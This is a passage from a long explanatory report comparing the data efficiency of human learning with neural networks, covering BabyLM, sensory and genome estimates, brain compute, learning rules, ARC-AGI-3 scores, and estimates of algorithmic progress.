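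Much larger training sets improve scores on BLiMP, the grammar test, only slightly. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, found that some entries did about as well on it as a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, but the entries scored below both Llama and people on a set of language-understanding tasks. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports that winners of the first round outperformed Llama 2 in the organisers' evaluation. For English grammar, then, an ordinary network needs at most a few times more text than a child, rather than 75,000 times more.

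The models are much worse at learning from instructions. Charpentier and colleagues wanted to test them by putting tasks in the prompt, but 100 million words of training data was too little for reliable in-context learning. In the models Olsson studied, induction heads, the circuits that continue a repeated sequence, formed only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, about 20 to 40 times the size of the larger BabyLM collection. A child who has heard far fewer words can learn a new board game from someone explaining the rules. In a study of conversational norms from the same round of BabyLM, such as being relevant and saying enough, models trained on 100 million words did much worse than children.

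Progress has also been slow. In the 100-million-word contest in 2025, the winner on language tasks scored 58.4. The best version of the previous year's winning design scored 63.0 after the organisers retrained it under the new rules, which allow at most ten passes over the text. The organisers set that limit because they think it implausible that a child hears the same words dozens or hundreds of times. The fourth edition, BabyLM 2026, keeps the same word limits and adds a contest in English, Dutch and Chinese.

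### What the senses add

Children also see, hear and touch the things that people talk about. In 2024, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, estimated that a four-year-old has seen far more data than a language model has read. He multiplied 2 million optic nerve fibres by 10 bytes a second and by 16,000 waking hours, which gives about 1.15 million gigabytes. A training set of 10 trillion tokens at 2 bytes each is only 20,000 gigabytes, 57 times less.

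A 2026 forum post (hereafter the "Dissolving" post), which aims to dissolve the gap between people and deep learning, corrects this estimate. Koch and colleagues measured signals from guinea-pig retinas in 2006 and estimated that each fibre in the human eye carries about 10 bits a second, an eighth of LeCun's figure. The two eyes see mostly the same things, so the post counts the second eye as adding only 20%. The total is then about 12 million bits a second, or $2.4 \times 10^{15}$ bits by age 12. The largest open training sets now have about 40 trillion tokens. At roughly 4 bits per token, that is $1.6 \times 10^{14}$ bits, so the 12-year-old has still received 15 times as much.

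Patel, by contrast, thinks that a person's sensory input up to adulthood comes to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens, far less than a model's training set. We can reach a number in that range by supposing that a model takes in one picture a second and turns each into 250 tokens, which makes eighteen years of waking life about 95 billion tokens, or less than a hundredth of Llama 3's data. If we count bits from the retina instead, the child has more data than Llama 3. The comparison depends almost entirely on how much of what the eye sees is redundant, as when a view barely changes from one second to the next.

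People who are blind from birth give a more useful test. In a comment on the post, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain might learn, estimates that more than 99% of the data that reach the brain are visual. Yet he points out that people who are blind, or both deaf and blind, are about as intelligent as anyone else, except at things that depend directly on the missing sense. Byrnes adds that anyone who counts a child's vision should also count the pictures that frontier models train on. Patel points out that deaf people who communicate by signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words and still become fully capable adults.

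This is a strong argument against explaining human learning by the sheer number of bits. It is weaker against the idea that words are easier to learn when they are connected to things, because no human learns language from text alone. A blind child still handles cups, falls over, and finds out what happens when a cup falls.

Experiments on models haven't settled the question. In 2024, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a network on 61 hours of video and speech from a camera on one child's head. The network could then match common words to the right picture out of four about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. So a network can learn some word meanings from a small sample of a child's experience. But adding pictures hasn't helped much in BabyLM. No entry beat the organisers' own image-and-text models in 2024, and *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) calls the use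 of visual information a significant challenge for current designs. The only entry in 2025 also failed to beat the organisers' models. The organisers think this may be partly because they supplied features from a fixed image network, which entrants could not train together with the language model.

### Talking with people

Frank's other explanation is that children take part in conversations. Adults simplify their speech and respond to what the child just said, whereas a language model mostly learns from text written for somebody else.

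A learner who can ask questions can need far less data. Suppose the task is to find a cut-off between 1 and 1,000, and each example is a number labelled "below" or "above". A learner who chooses the numbers can halve the range each time and find the cut-off in about 10 questions. A learner who gets random numbers has to wait until the ones on either side of the cut-off turn up, which takes on the order of 1,000 examples.

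BabyLM added a contest in 2025 that let a larger model respond to the one in training. In the winning entry, the small model wrote endings for stories and a Llama model scored them. Charpentier and colleagues conclude that interaction is not yet as effective as training on ordinary text. This result is weak evidence about how much interaction helps children, who can choose what to ask and get answers from someone who can see what they're looking at.

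Parents do not usually teach in a carefully planned order, and such an order has not helped models much. Training on easier text first has been popular in every BabyLM round, but changing the network or its training objective has worked better.

### What fits in a genome

Evolution may have done much of the learning in advance. On this view, a newborn's brain resembles a pretrained model, and hundreds of millions of years of natural selection count as its training.

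Patel replies that the genome is too small to hold the knowledge in a pretrained model. He puts the genome at 3 gigabytes, but it is closer to 0.75, because it has about 3 billion base pairs and each of the four possible pairs takes 2 bits to encode. A model with 5 trillion parameters, his rough figure for frontier models, takes up 10,000 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between its neurons. Even if the genome only encoded the strengths of these synapses, it would have about one bit for every 17,000 of them.

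At the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured, the genome could hold about as much information as a 1.7-billion-parameter model can memorise. That is a substantial amount, but most of the genome is needed to build the rest of the body, so evolution can't have stored anything like a training set's worth of facts in it.

A short piece of code can still greatly reduce the amount of data a learner needs. The instruction to apply the same filter everywhere in an image takes only a few lines, yet it accounted for most of the difference between the best and worst learners on the CIFAR-10 photographs. The genome could easily hold many such instructions for wiring a brain. Frank cites both the theory that infants are born with basic notions of objects, agents and events and the theory that they are born only with constraints that make them learn such notions quickly.

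Evolution could also have supplied goals. The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone thinks the brain's loss functions, which determine what it learns, may have been evolution's more important contribution. Researchers have copied one of these goals, curiosity. In 2020, DeepMind's Agent57 used rewards for novelty to beat a standard human score on all 57 Atari games in the usual set, including games where earlier agents almost never scored a point. But it needed nearly 80 billion frames of play, so curiosity by itself doesn't make a network learn as fast as a person.

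Patel's better argument concerns learning after pretraining. If a model needs trillions of tokens only to catch up with evolution, then once pretrained it should learn a new skill about as efficiently as a person does. But he says it needs hundreds of experts to write examples for each new skill, while an educated adult doesn't need a hundred professors to learn another programming language. The "Dissolving" post answers that a model can often use an unfamiliar programming library after reading its documentation once. These are different kinds of learning, because training on the experts' examples changes the model's parameters, while the documentation only goes into its prompt.

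### A game without familiar cues

An experiment by Dubey and colleagues in 2018 shows how much people depend on what they already know. They built a simple video game with ladders, spikes, a key and a door, then made versions that removed the cues players use. Some versions replaced the meaningful objects with plain blocks, or used background textures to hide which surfaces and ladders were usable. Others made things that worked alike look different, or turned the game on its side so that gravity pulled sideways.

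Most of these changes slowed people down considerably. Removing the main visual cues about objects all at once raised the time to finish from under 2 minutes to over 20. Players wandered almost at random, and many said they resorted to memorising which moves worked. On a smaller, related game, removing the meanings of objects hardly affected a curiosity-driven reinforcement-learning agent, because it had no prior knowledge that spikes are dangerous, but the agent did slow down when similar things no longer looked alike.

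So a large part of people's speed in new games comes from prior knowledge. As the "Dissolving" post notes, even the hardest versions left players with plenty of it, since they still knew how to move around a space and expected objects to persist. The tenfold slowdown is therefore a minimum estimate of how much prior knowledge speeds people up. But the experiment can't separate what evolution supplied from what the players learned as children. If they learned this knowledge from a few years of ordinary life, that learning was efficient too.

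A game-playing program that Pedro Tsividis and colleagues wrote in 2021 supports the same conclusion. It had built-in ideas about objects, physics, agents and goals, and it learned dozens of Atari-style games about as quickly as people do. One commenter on the post takes this as evidence that human efficiency comes from priors, and that known learning algorithms are sufficient once those priors are in place. Byrnes objects that the program wasn't a deep-learning system, so it can't show that a deep network with the same priors would learn as fast. The result also doesn't show how to give a network such ideas without writing them by hand.

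### A very large network with very little data

The brain is also bigger than any current model. Patel compares its 100 trillion synapses with about 5 trillion parameters, which makes the brain 20 times larger. The "Dissolving" post uses 150 trillion synapses and a rumoured 10 trillion parameters for Claude Mythos, which makes the brain 15 times larger.

Larger networks need less data, but under the corrected Chinchilla formula the reduction is too small to close the gap with humans. A model 20 times larger than the compute-optimal size needs about a quarter of the data to reach the same loss, and even an infinitely large one would need a seventh. The formula may not apply to the brain at all, because no experiment has come anywhere near the brain's ratio of synapses to words. Chinchilla had one parameter for every 20 tokens, whereas an adult has about 500,000 synapses for every word heard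 or read.

In Gülbahar and colleagues' experiments, standard networks performed worse when they had too many parameters for the amount of text they were trained on. With 10 million words, the best standard model had only 29 million parameters. With 100 million words, the best on average was the largest they tried, which had 1.2 billion parameters, or about 9 per token. A network with 100 trillion parameters would need very effective protection against overfitting to benefit from its size. Kim's team achieved some of this protection with strong weight decay, but only for far smaller models.

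Nobody knows how many parameters a synapse is worth, either. In 2015, Bartol and colleagues measured synapses in a rat's hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, and estimated that their sizes can store about 4.7 bits each, close to the 3.6 bits that Morris found per parameter. But these figures measure storage, not computation. In 2021, Beniaguev and colleagues needed a network of 5 to 8 layers to reproduce the behaviour of a detailed simulation of a single cortical neuron. That may make a synapse worth many parameters, or much of the neuron's complicated behaviour may not matter. Byrnes gives the example of a transistor, which takes a 22-parameter model to describe physically even though a computer uses it only as a switch.

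### How much the brain computes

A common estimate is that the brain performs the equivalent of $10^{15}$ operations a second. One way to get there is to suppose that each of 100 trillion synapses passes on one signal a second and that each signal is worth ten operations. Over $10^9$ seconds, or about 32 years, that comes to

$$10^{15} \times 10^{9} = 10^{24}$$

operations. In September 2025, the largest training run for which Epoch AI had published an estimate was xAI's Grok 4, at about $5 \times 10^{26}$, or 500 times as much.

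The figure for the brain is very uncertain. Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy reviewed the evidence and gave a main range of $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$ operations a second. At the low end, the Grok 4 run used 50,000 times as much computation as a brain does in 32 years, and at the high end only 5 times as much. Much of the disagreement is about how much of the activity inside a neuron is useful computation. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that $10^{15}$ operations a second would be enough to match the brain, given the right software, which nobody has.

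By the middle estimate, a person's brain performs about $5.7 \times 10^{23}$ operations by the age of 18. Chinchilla's training took almost the same number, $5.9 \times 10^{23}$, but used 7,000 times as many words. The brain therefore learns from little text but uses a lot of computation per word, much like the ensembles and repeated passes in Kim's experiments. This can't be the whole explanation, because an 18-year-old can hold a job and learn to drive, which Chinchilla couldn't. The brain therefore also got more out of the same amount of computation, and it used a large share of that computation to see and move.

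Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, thinks the true requirement is much lower. He guesses that a single consumer gaming GPU could run human-level AI at human speed, and even train it from scratch. He expects training to take a thousand times less compute than it did for language models in 2022. His estimate depends on his own views about which computations the brain performs, and no working system exists to check it against.

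### Whether the brain has a better learning rule

If the brain does learn more from each example, its synapses might change according to a better rule than backpropagation. Neuroscientists don't know what rule the brain uses, but it is unlikely to be backpropagation in its usual form.

The two-weight network from the start of this report shows one reason to doubt that the brain learns by backpropagation. The derivative for its first weight, −8, depended on the value of its second weight, 1. In the brain, adjusting an early synapse would likewise require information about the strength of a later one, but signals in a neuron travel mainly in one direction. Backpropagation also needs the network to stop, send its errors backwards and update every layer in step, and nobody has found the brain doing this.

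Researchers have proposed several rules that avoid these problems. In 2016, Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues replaced the second weight in that calculation with a fixed random number. If the number is 0.5, the derivative is −4, which is half the correct size but still moves the first weight in the right direction. If the number is negative, the weight moves in the wrong direction at first. In larger networks, the forward weights tend to gradually align with the random ones during training, and the network still learns.

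In predictive coding, each layer predicts the activity of its neighbour. The network adjusts its activity over many rounds until the remaining prediction errors settle, and each synapse then changes using only the activity and error next to it. Whittington and Bogacz showed in 2017 that this can closely approximate backpropagation. But the repeated rounds take extra computation on a GPU, which is typical of biologically plausible learning rules. Some run the network repeatedly before each update, and others need helper networks. Bartunov and colleagues tested several of these rules in 2018 and found that they did far worse than backpropagation on ImageNet, although some had performed comparably on handwritten digits.

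Engineers have no reason to prefer a learning rule designed around slow, noisy neurons with only local signals. The "Dissolving" post points out that they have also searched hard for better ways to use gradients, and that the optimiser Adam is still widely used after more than ten years. Newer optimisers such as Muon improve on Adam, but far too little to explain a thousands-fold gap.

Geoffrey Hinton, who helped to popularise backpropagation in 1986, suggested in 2023 that it may be a better learning rule than the one the brain uses. By his estimate, a large language model of that time had at most about a trillion connections, yet it contained far more knowledge than any person has with 100 trillion. Backpropagation seems to be very good at storing a lot of knowledge in few connections. The brain may still be better at learning from few examples. A person has a huge number of synapses and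 only about two billion seconds of life in which to learn, while a model has comparatively few parameters and as much text as its developer can find.

Some evidence suggests that a brain-like learning rule can help when data are scarce. Yuhang Song and colleagues argued in 2024 that the brain first settles into the neural activity that learning should produce, and only then changes its synapses. They give the example of a bear that sees a river and expects to hear water and smell fish. If the bear can't hear the water one day because its ear is injured, backpropagation weakens connections that both expectations share, so the bear also becomes less likely to expect the smell of fish. If the activity settles first, other connections can compensate, and the bear still expects to smell fish. In simulations, networks that learned this way did better than networks trained with backpropagation when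 they had few examples or saw them one at a time. The networks were small and the tasks were simple, so it isn't clear that the advantage would last at a larger scale.

The brain's rule for changing synapses may matter less for fast learning than the abilities built on top of it, such as planning, recalling single events, and choosing what to pay attention to. A brain with these abilities could learn quickly even if its rule were close to backpropagation.

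### Learning to drive

Many of these explanations apply to learning to drive. Patel says that a teenager needs about 20 hours of practice, and that Waymo and Tesla have needed three or four orders of magnitude more data, even counting the teenager's 16 years of experience with the physical world.

The comparison depends heavily on what we count. A 16-year-old has been awake for about 93,000 hours. Tesla's customers have driven 10 billion miles with its supervised self-driving software, which at 30 miles an hour is 330 million hours, or about 3,600 times as long. Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles by themselves, which at the same speed is only about 70 times as long as the teenager has been awake. Neither figure measures training data very well, because Tesla doesn't necessarily train on every mile its customers drive, and Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles.

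According to the "Dissolving" post, teenagers need only 30 hours to learn to drive because they are adapting a brain that has been training for nearly two decades. The post's other explanation is that self-driving networks are much smaller than the brain and have to make up for their size with data. Tesla's current in-car computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters at 4 bits each, while the brain has more than 4,000 times as many synapses. Waymo and Tesla already train their software inside learned simulations of traffic, so the lack of a world model can't be what holds them back.

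Byrnes accepts that it is unfair to compare 30 hours of practice with Waymo's entire training set, but he argues that the fair comparison also favours the brain. In that comparison, a general learning algorithm would spend the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, and then get 30 hours of practice in a real car. Byrnes says no known algorithm could then drive as well as a person. If one could, somebody would have used it, because that would have been far easier than what the car companies did.

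The post's author replies that a network large enough to learn that way might not fit in a car, so companies had little reason to build one. The author also gives about a 60% chance that a greatly enlarged version of EfficientZero V2, a game-playing agent, could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. That version would need over a thousand times the memory of Tesla's computer. Two years of non-stop driving is 17,500 hours, which is fewer hours than a teenager has been awake but nearly 600 times the driving practice a teenager gets. The author agrees that some ideas are still missing, especially for training a world model whose knowledge carries over to new situations.

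On this example, Byrnes's argument is stronger. Tesla's network is small because a car's computer is limited, but that doesn't explain why no laboratory has shown a much larger network learning to drive in 30 hours in a data centre. This would be very impressive even if the network could never fit in a car. It might also be very expensive, so the lack of a demonstration doesn't prove that nobody could do it.

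Byrnes also disagrees with the post about imagined practice. The post treats it as a way to get more from each real experience, and suggests that the brain does the same when it replays memories. Byrnes answers that people replaying a memory mostly stop paying attention to the world, so the replay takes the place of new data rather than adding to it. He doesn't find it plausible that people also run vast numbers of simulations unconsciously. Rats do replay recent routes many times faster than they ran them, at rest and asleep, but nobody has shown that this gives an animal anything like thousands of lifetimes of extra practice.

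Byrnes concedes that the explanation by size is coherent, but rejects it because brains differ from language models in many other ways. Brains keep learning throughout life and plan with a model of the world, and the circuits of the cortex look nothing like the layers of a transformer. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he describes the cortex as a more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts out random, and takes it as proof that much better algorithms remain to be discovered. The post's author thinks familiar methods can close most of the gap, but will usually need more computation.

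The known ways to save data don't yet explain the whole gap in text. Llama 3 trained on 75,000 times as many words as Patel's 18-year-old. A network 20 times larger might cut the data needed by a factor of 4, and the best recipe in the Slowrun cut it by a factor of about 13. These savings probably overlap, because both use extra parameters and computation to make up for missing data. Even if they multiplied perfectly, a factor of about 1,400 would remain. The senses, inherited priors, the model's greater breadth of knowledge, and any better algorithm could account for it, but nobody can say how much each contributes.

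Both sides also depend on untested premises. The post's argument holds only if a synapse is worth at least about one parameter and the benefits of size continue at ratios of parameters to data far beyond any experiment. Byrnes's argument requires the cortex to run one fairly simple algorithm that would also be efficient on a GPU, but neuroscientists don't agree on what even one cortical layer does. The most direct test would be to train a very large network on everything one child sees, hears and does. Twelve years of waking life is about 55,000 hours, but SAYCam, the head-camera video collection Vong used, has fewer than 500 hours from three children.

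## Tests of how fast trained systems learn something new

A language model is already trained by the time anyone uses it, just as a teenager has already learned a lot before taking driving lessons. How quickly the model can learn a task it wasn't prepared for usually matters more to users than how much data it needed in training.

### Intelligence as efficiency

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (François Chollet, 2019) proposes defining intelligence as efficiency at learning new skills. It argues that skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce it with enough built-in knowledge or training data. A table that looks up the most similar past situation could master a video game if its developer could generate unlimited examples. OpenAI's program for the game Dota 2 trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top players, but within days of its public release, weaker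 players found strategies that reliably defeated it.

Chollet's measure therefore divides a system's skill by what the system had to work with. In simplified form, it is the average over a range of tasks of

$$\frac{\text{skill reached} \times \text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

Priors are the information about the task that the system had beforehand, and experience is the information it received while learning. Generalisation difficulty is the share of the final solution that the training tasks don't supply. Chollet defines these quantities using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output.

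Gurevich (2024) points out in *On a measure of intelligence* that this makes the result depend on the programming language. Suppose a solution takes 100 bits to write from scratch, but only 1 bit for someone who already has the solution to the training tasks. The generalisation difficulty is then 1/100. In a language where every program is a million bits longer, it is 1,000,001/1,000,100, or almost 1. Real languages differ far less, and Gurevich accepts that one could choose a single language with little built-in knowledge. But small puzzles have short solutions, so even a modest difference between languages could matter.

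Nobody can compute the shortest program, so Chollet instead designs tests that try to hold priors equal. They draw only on "core knowledge" that people have at birth or acquire soon afterwards, such as the idea that objects persist. This favours people, whose speed in new games depends heavily on such priors. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that the approach may end up measuring aptitude for one class of puzzle. Chollet agrees that human intelligence is specialised. People are very good at two-dimensional navigation, worse in three dimensions and very bad in four, so a test built from four-dimensional puzzles would make them look like slow learners.

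### Games without instructions

In Chollet's first two tests, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must find the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other. In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, released a third test made of unfamiliar games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid and can press a few keys or click on a cell, but isn't told what the keys do or how to win. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

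The foundation's technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), says people can solve 100% of the games. This means at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it on their first attempt, not that a typical person would finish them all.

An agent's score on a level depends on how many actions it took. *VISTA* (2026) gives the official formula as

$$S = \min\left(1.15, \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

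where $a$ is the agent's number of actions and $h$ is roughly the median for people who finished the level. In the technical paper's example, a person needs 10 actions and the agent needs 100, so the agent scores $(10/100)^2$, or 1%. With 20 actions it would have scored 25%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first carries 1/15 of the weight and the last 5/15, so an agent that matches people on three levels and never finishes the fourth gets 6/15, or 40%.

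The paper's example couldn't occur on the official leaderboard, because the foundation stops an agent after five times as many actions as a human took. The agent would reach that limit at 50 actions and score zero.

### From half a per cent to eighty

The foundation measures models through a harness, the software that shows the model each screen and passes its moves back to the game. These are some of the scores on the foundation's private games, in per cent:

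| Date | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50 | – |
| By July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8 | – |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2 | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| December 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |
| December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | – |

The December figures come from a short news report, Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026), and are less certain than the rest. The March figure uses a revised scoring rule. The original rule compared agents with the second-best of ten people and gave Opus 4.6 a score of 0.25%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*.

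An agent that finished only the first level of every five-level game, at human speed, would score 6.7%. So in March the best model was failing most of these easy levels or finishing them very slowly.

Astra's 99.9% is not comparable with the earlier scores. With the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses the history when it gets long. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the Adapter to Sol's 7.8% with the Standard harness. With the Adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none", well above its best result with the Standard harness.

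The Standard harness is better for comparing companies' models, but the Adapter is closer to the conditions people played under, since people remember what they were thinking on the previous move. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra with the Adapter beat the human baseline on 96% of levels and used about half as many actions on average. ARC Prize had expected that people would still need fewer actions than models even after models could finish the games.

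By this measure, Astra learns new games with less experience than a typical successful player. But the measure doesn't count thinking between moves, and the 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while the foundation paid its human testers about $13 for each game they tried. It also doesn't count everything Astra learned in training, which Chollet's formula would count against Astra as priors. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is general AI, and notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

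### Why the scores rose

Models did get better at working out rules during a game. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes an analysis of 160 earlier runs. In it, Claude Opus 4.7 had learned by its sixth move that one action rotated a container and another poured paint, but it never worked out from this that it had to line up the container before pouring. GPT-5.5 mistook a game about key combinations for Breakout. Astra, by contrast, invented a compact notation for each game and used it to record positions, rules and the next steps of its plan.

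Some of the early failures may have had little to do with learning. *DiG-bench* (2026) converted five of the public games into short strings of text, and Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared every level of all five, although it had scored 0.40% on the official test. The text versions weren't exact copies, and the public games are easier than the private ones, but the model could apparently infer rules of this kind when the games weren't shown as grids. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that perception wasn't the obstacle, because Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one public game with a harness that researchers at Duke University had built for games of this kind. But it scored zero on another game with the same harness, so the obstacle may differ from game to game.

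Training on similar puzzles probably helped too. A developer can have a model generate millions of puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning. The foundation thinks something like this happened with the two older tests, intentionally or not. Google's Gemini 3 used ARC's numbering of colours in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the numbering.

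The evidence from the games is less direct. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after their format had become public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares Opus 5's jump on ARC-AGI-3 with its much smaller improvement over Opus 4.8 on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. On a Witness puzzle with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move. On another game, which combined rules in a less familiar way, Opus 5 did worse than Opus 4.8.

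So the rise is probably due to better learning, more relevant practice and better handling of memory, and outsiders can't tell how much each contributed without knowing what the companies trained on. Practice of this kind is a legitimate way to get better at learning, and TabPFN became good at unfamiliar tables by training on artificial ones. But if a model has practised thousands of similar games, its results measure how fast it learns within that genre, and users will often want it to learn something outside it.

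### Small networks that train only on puzzles

Scores and costs on the older tests have also changed quickly. In the 2025 competition, the winning entry scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2 at about $0.20 a puzzle. That December, ARC Prize listed the best commercial model at 37.6% for $2.20 a puzzle, and a system that repeatedly refined another model's answers at 54% for $30. By July 2026 Opus 5 had reached 90.4%, and in December the winning competition entry scored 91.25% without internet access. The winners' press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*, also reports this result.

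Some much smaller networks do surprisingly well without pretraining on text. ARC Prize gave its top paper award for 2025 to Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's tiny recursive network, which has 7 million parameters and repeatedly revises its answer. The network scored about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. Isaac Liao's CompressARC trains a new 76,000-parameter network on each puzzle alone for about 20 minutes. It solved 20% of ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation puzzles. Faisal reports 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2 for a 76-million-parameter model trained from scratch.

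These networks learn each puzzle by gradient descent rather than from a prompt. They train on its worked examples, usually with many rotated and recoloured copies, so learning from a handful of examples takes a great deal of computation.

Built-in assumptions also make a big difference. In *ARC Is a Vision Problem!* (2025), Keya Hu and colleagues treated each puzzle as an image to transform. They placed the grids on a larger canvas, moved and rescaled them at random during training, and used a standard image network with 18 million parameters. The network scored 54.5% on ARC-AGI-1, about twice the score of a similar network without these visual assumptions, and a combination of networks reached 60.4%, close to an average person's score. Convolution had helped in the same way on the CIFAR-10 photographs.

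A system can get a respectable score without a neural network. Case and Danger (2026) built one called AlexNot, described in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. It searches for short programs with the help of hand-written detectors for core knowledge. In their own tests, it solved 13.3% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at $0.000035 each. Adding it to the 2025 winner raised the combined score to 31.5% on the competition leaderboard, so it must have solved puzzles that the network missed. Like the small networks, AlexNot gets its efficiency from priors that its designers chose for these puzzles, and it can't use them to read a manual or fix a program.

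### Learning from a book in the prompt

Language models can learn from a much wider range of material, because in-context learning works on any text. Researchers need to test it on material that the model can't have learned in training.

In 2023, Garrett Tanzer and colleagues tested how well models could translate Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the web, when given a grammar book, a word list and a few hundred translated sentences. On a scale from 0 to 100 that measures overlap with a correct translation, the best model scored 45.8 when translating into Kalamang, and a person who had studied the same material scored 57.0. The next year, Google reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro, with the whole book in its prompt, did about as well as that person.

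The result was impressive, but the model may not have learned the grammar. Seth Aycock and colleagues later separated the book's explanations from its example sentences and found that almost all the benefit came from the examples. They got comparable results by training a small translation model on those sentences. A person, by contrast, can learn from a rule such as "the verb comes last" without seeing hundreds of verbs.

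*CL-bench* (2026), by Shihan Dou and colleagues, tests newer models on 500 documents with unfamiliar content, such as new rule systems and technical procedures. The best of the ten models tested, GPT-5.1, solved only 23.7% of the tasks. This score understates how much the model got right, because an answer must satisfy every item on a checklist that averages about 17 items. A model that got each item right 92% of the time, independently, would pass only about 24% of tasks. Still, one mistake in 12 is a lot when the instructions are provided. Companies have since released several stronger models.

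### When the session ends

A model holds what it learns from its prompt only in its internal activity. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 stores about 330 kilobytes of intermediate results for each token in the prompt, so a 100,000-token session produces about 33 gigabytes. The developer normally deletes these results when the session ends. The model can recompute them if someone kept the text, but otherwise what it learned from the prompt is lost.

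Losing even part of this state hurts performance. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's scores tripled when it kept its reasoning between moves and summarised old material instead of cutting it off. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* gives the new score as 38.3%. This is nearly five times the official 7.8%, not three, so the two figures probably come from different sets of games. On the games Astra solved both with and without the Adapter, it used 49% fewer tokens with the Adapter, presumably because it didn't have to work out the same things again.

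ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test what a player remembers a week later, since each person got only one attempt at each game. A person who came back to a game would probably need fewer moves, but a model would need its old notes to do the same, and those may leave out details that didn't seem important at the time.

Developers can make a lesson permanent by training the model on it, but the model often uses it less flexibly than it would if the lesson were in the prompt. In 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned models on made-up facts that gave a person's name followed by a description. Given the description, the models were no more likely to produce the right name than a random one, although models easily make this reversal when the fact is in the prompt. Andrew Lampinen and colleagues confirmed in 2025 that models often generalise better from facts in a prompt than from fine-tuning on the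 same facts. They recovered some of this flexibility by having a model write out what followed from each fact and adding those conclusions to the training data, but this takes extra computation for every fact.

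## The record of efficiency gains since 2012

Training a model to a given standard takes far less computation than it did in 2012. Researchers measure this by fixing a level of performance, such as a test score, and tracking how much training compute it takes to reach that level in later years. They call this reduction algorithmic progress. A method that gets the same result with half the compute has a compute-equivalent gain of 2. In 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI found that matching AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012, took 44 times less compute by 2019, or about 1.7 times less each year.

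The measure excludes gains from faster chips because it counts operations rather than hours or dollars. But all other gains, including those from better training data, count as algorithmic improvements.

### An estimate of 22,000

The first large estimate for language models came from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They gathered results for 231 models on a few standard collections of text. The models differed in size, data and date all at once, so the team took the Chinchilla formula and let the effective size of a network and of its training set grow with the year of publication $Y$:

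$$N_{\text{eff}} = N e^{a(Y-Y_0)}, \qquad D_{\text{eff}} = D e^{b(Y-Y_0)}$$

If $a$ is positive, a network from 2020 performs like a larger network from 2015. Effective compute grows at the rate $a + b$. According to the fit, the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, or fell by a factor of about 2.7 a year. The 95% interval is 4.5 to 14.3 months, or a factor of roughly 2 to 6 a year, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the same range.

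If the trend held from 2014 to 2023, efficiency improved by a factor of about 22,000. Over the same period, developers increased the compute they actually used by a factor of about a million, so even on this estimate most of the improvement came from bigger training runs.

The team was cautious about the 22,000 figure, since nothing in their data showed a gain of even 10,000. Newer models also tend to be bigger, so it is hard to separate the effects of better design and greater size statistically. The formula also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that true growth might be as much as nine times slower. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, who led the study, calls this a potentially devastating rebuttal.

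### Rebuilding the old models

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for the 22,000-fold efficiency gain by experiment. They took a small modern transformer, undid its improvements one at a time, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. The improvements included newer activation functions, better ways to encode the position of a word, and the Adam optimiser. Most cut the compute needed by less than a factor of 2.

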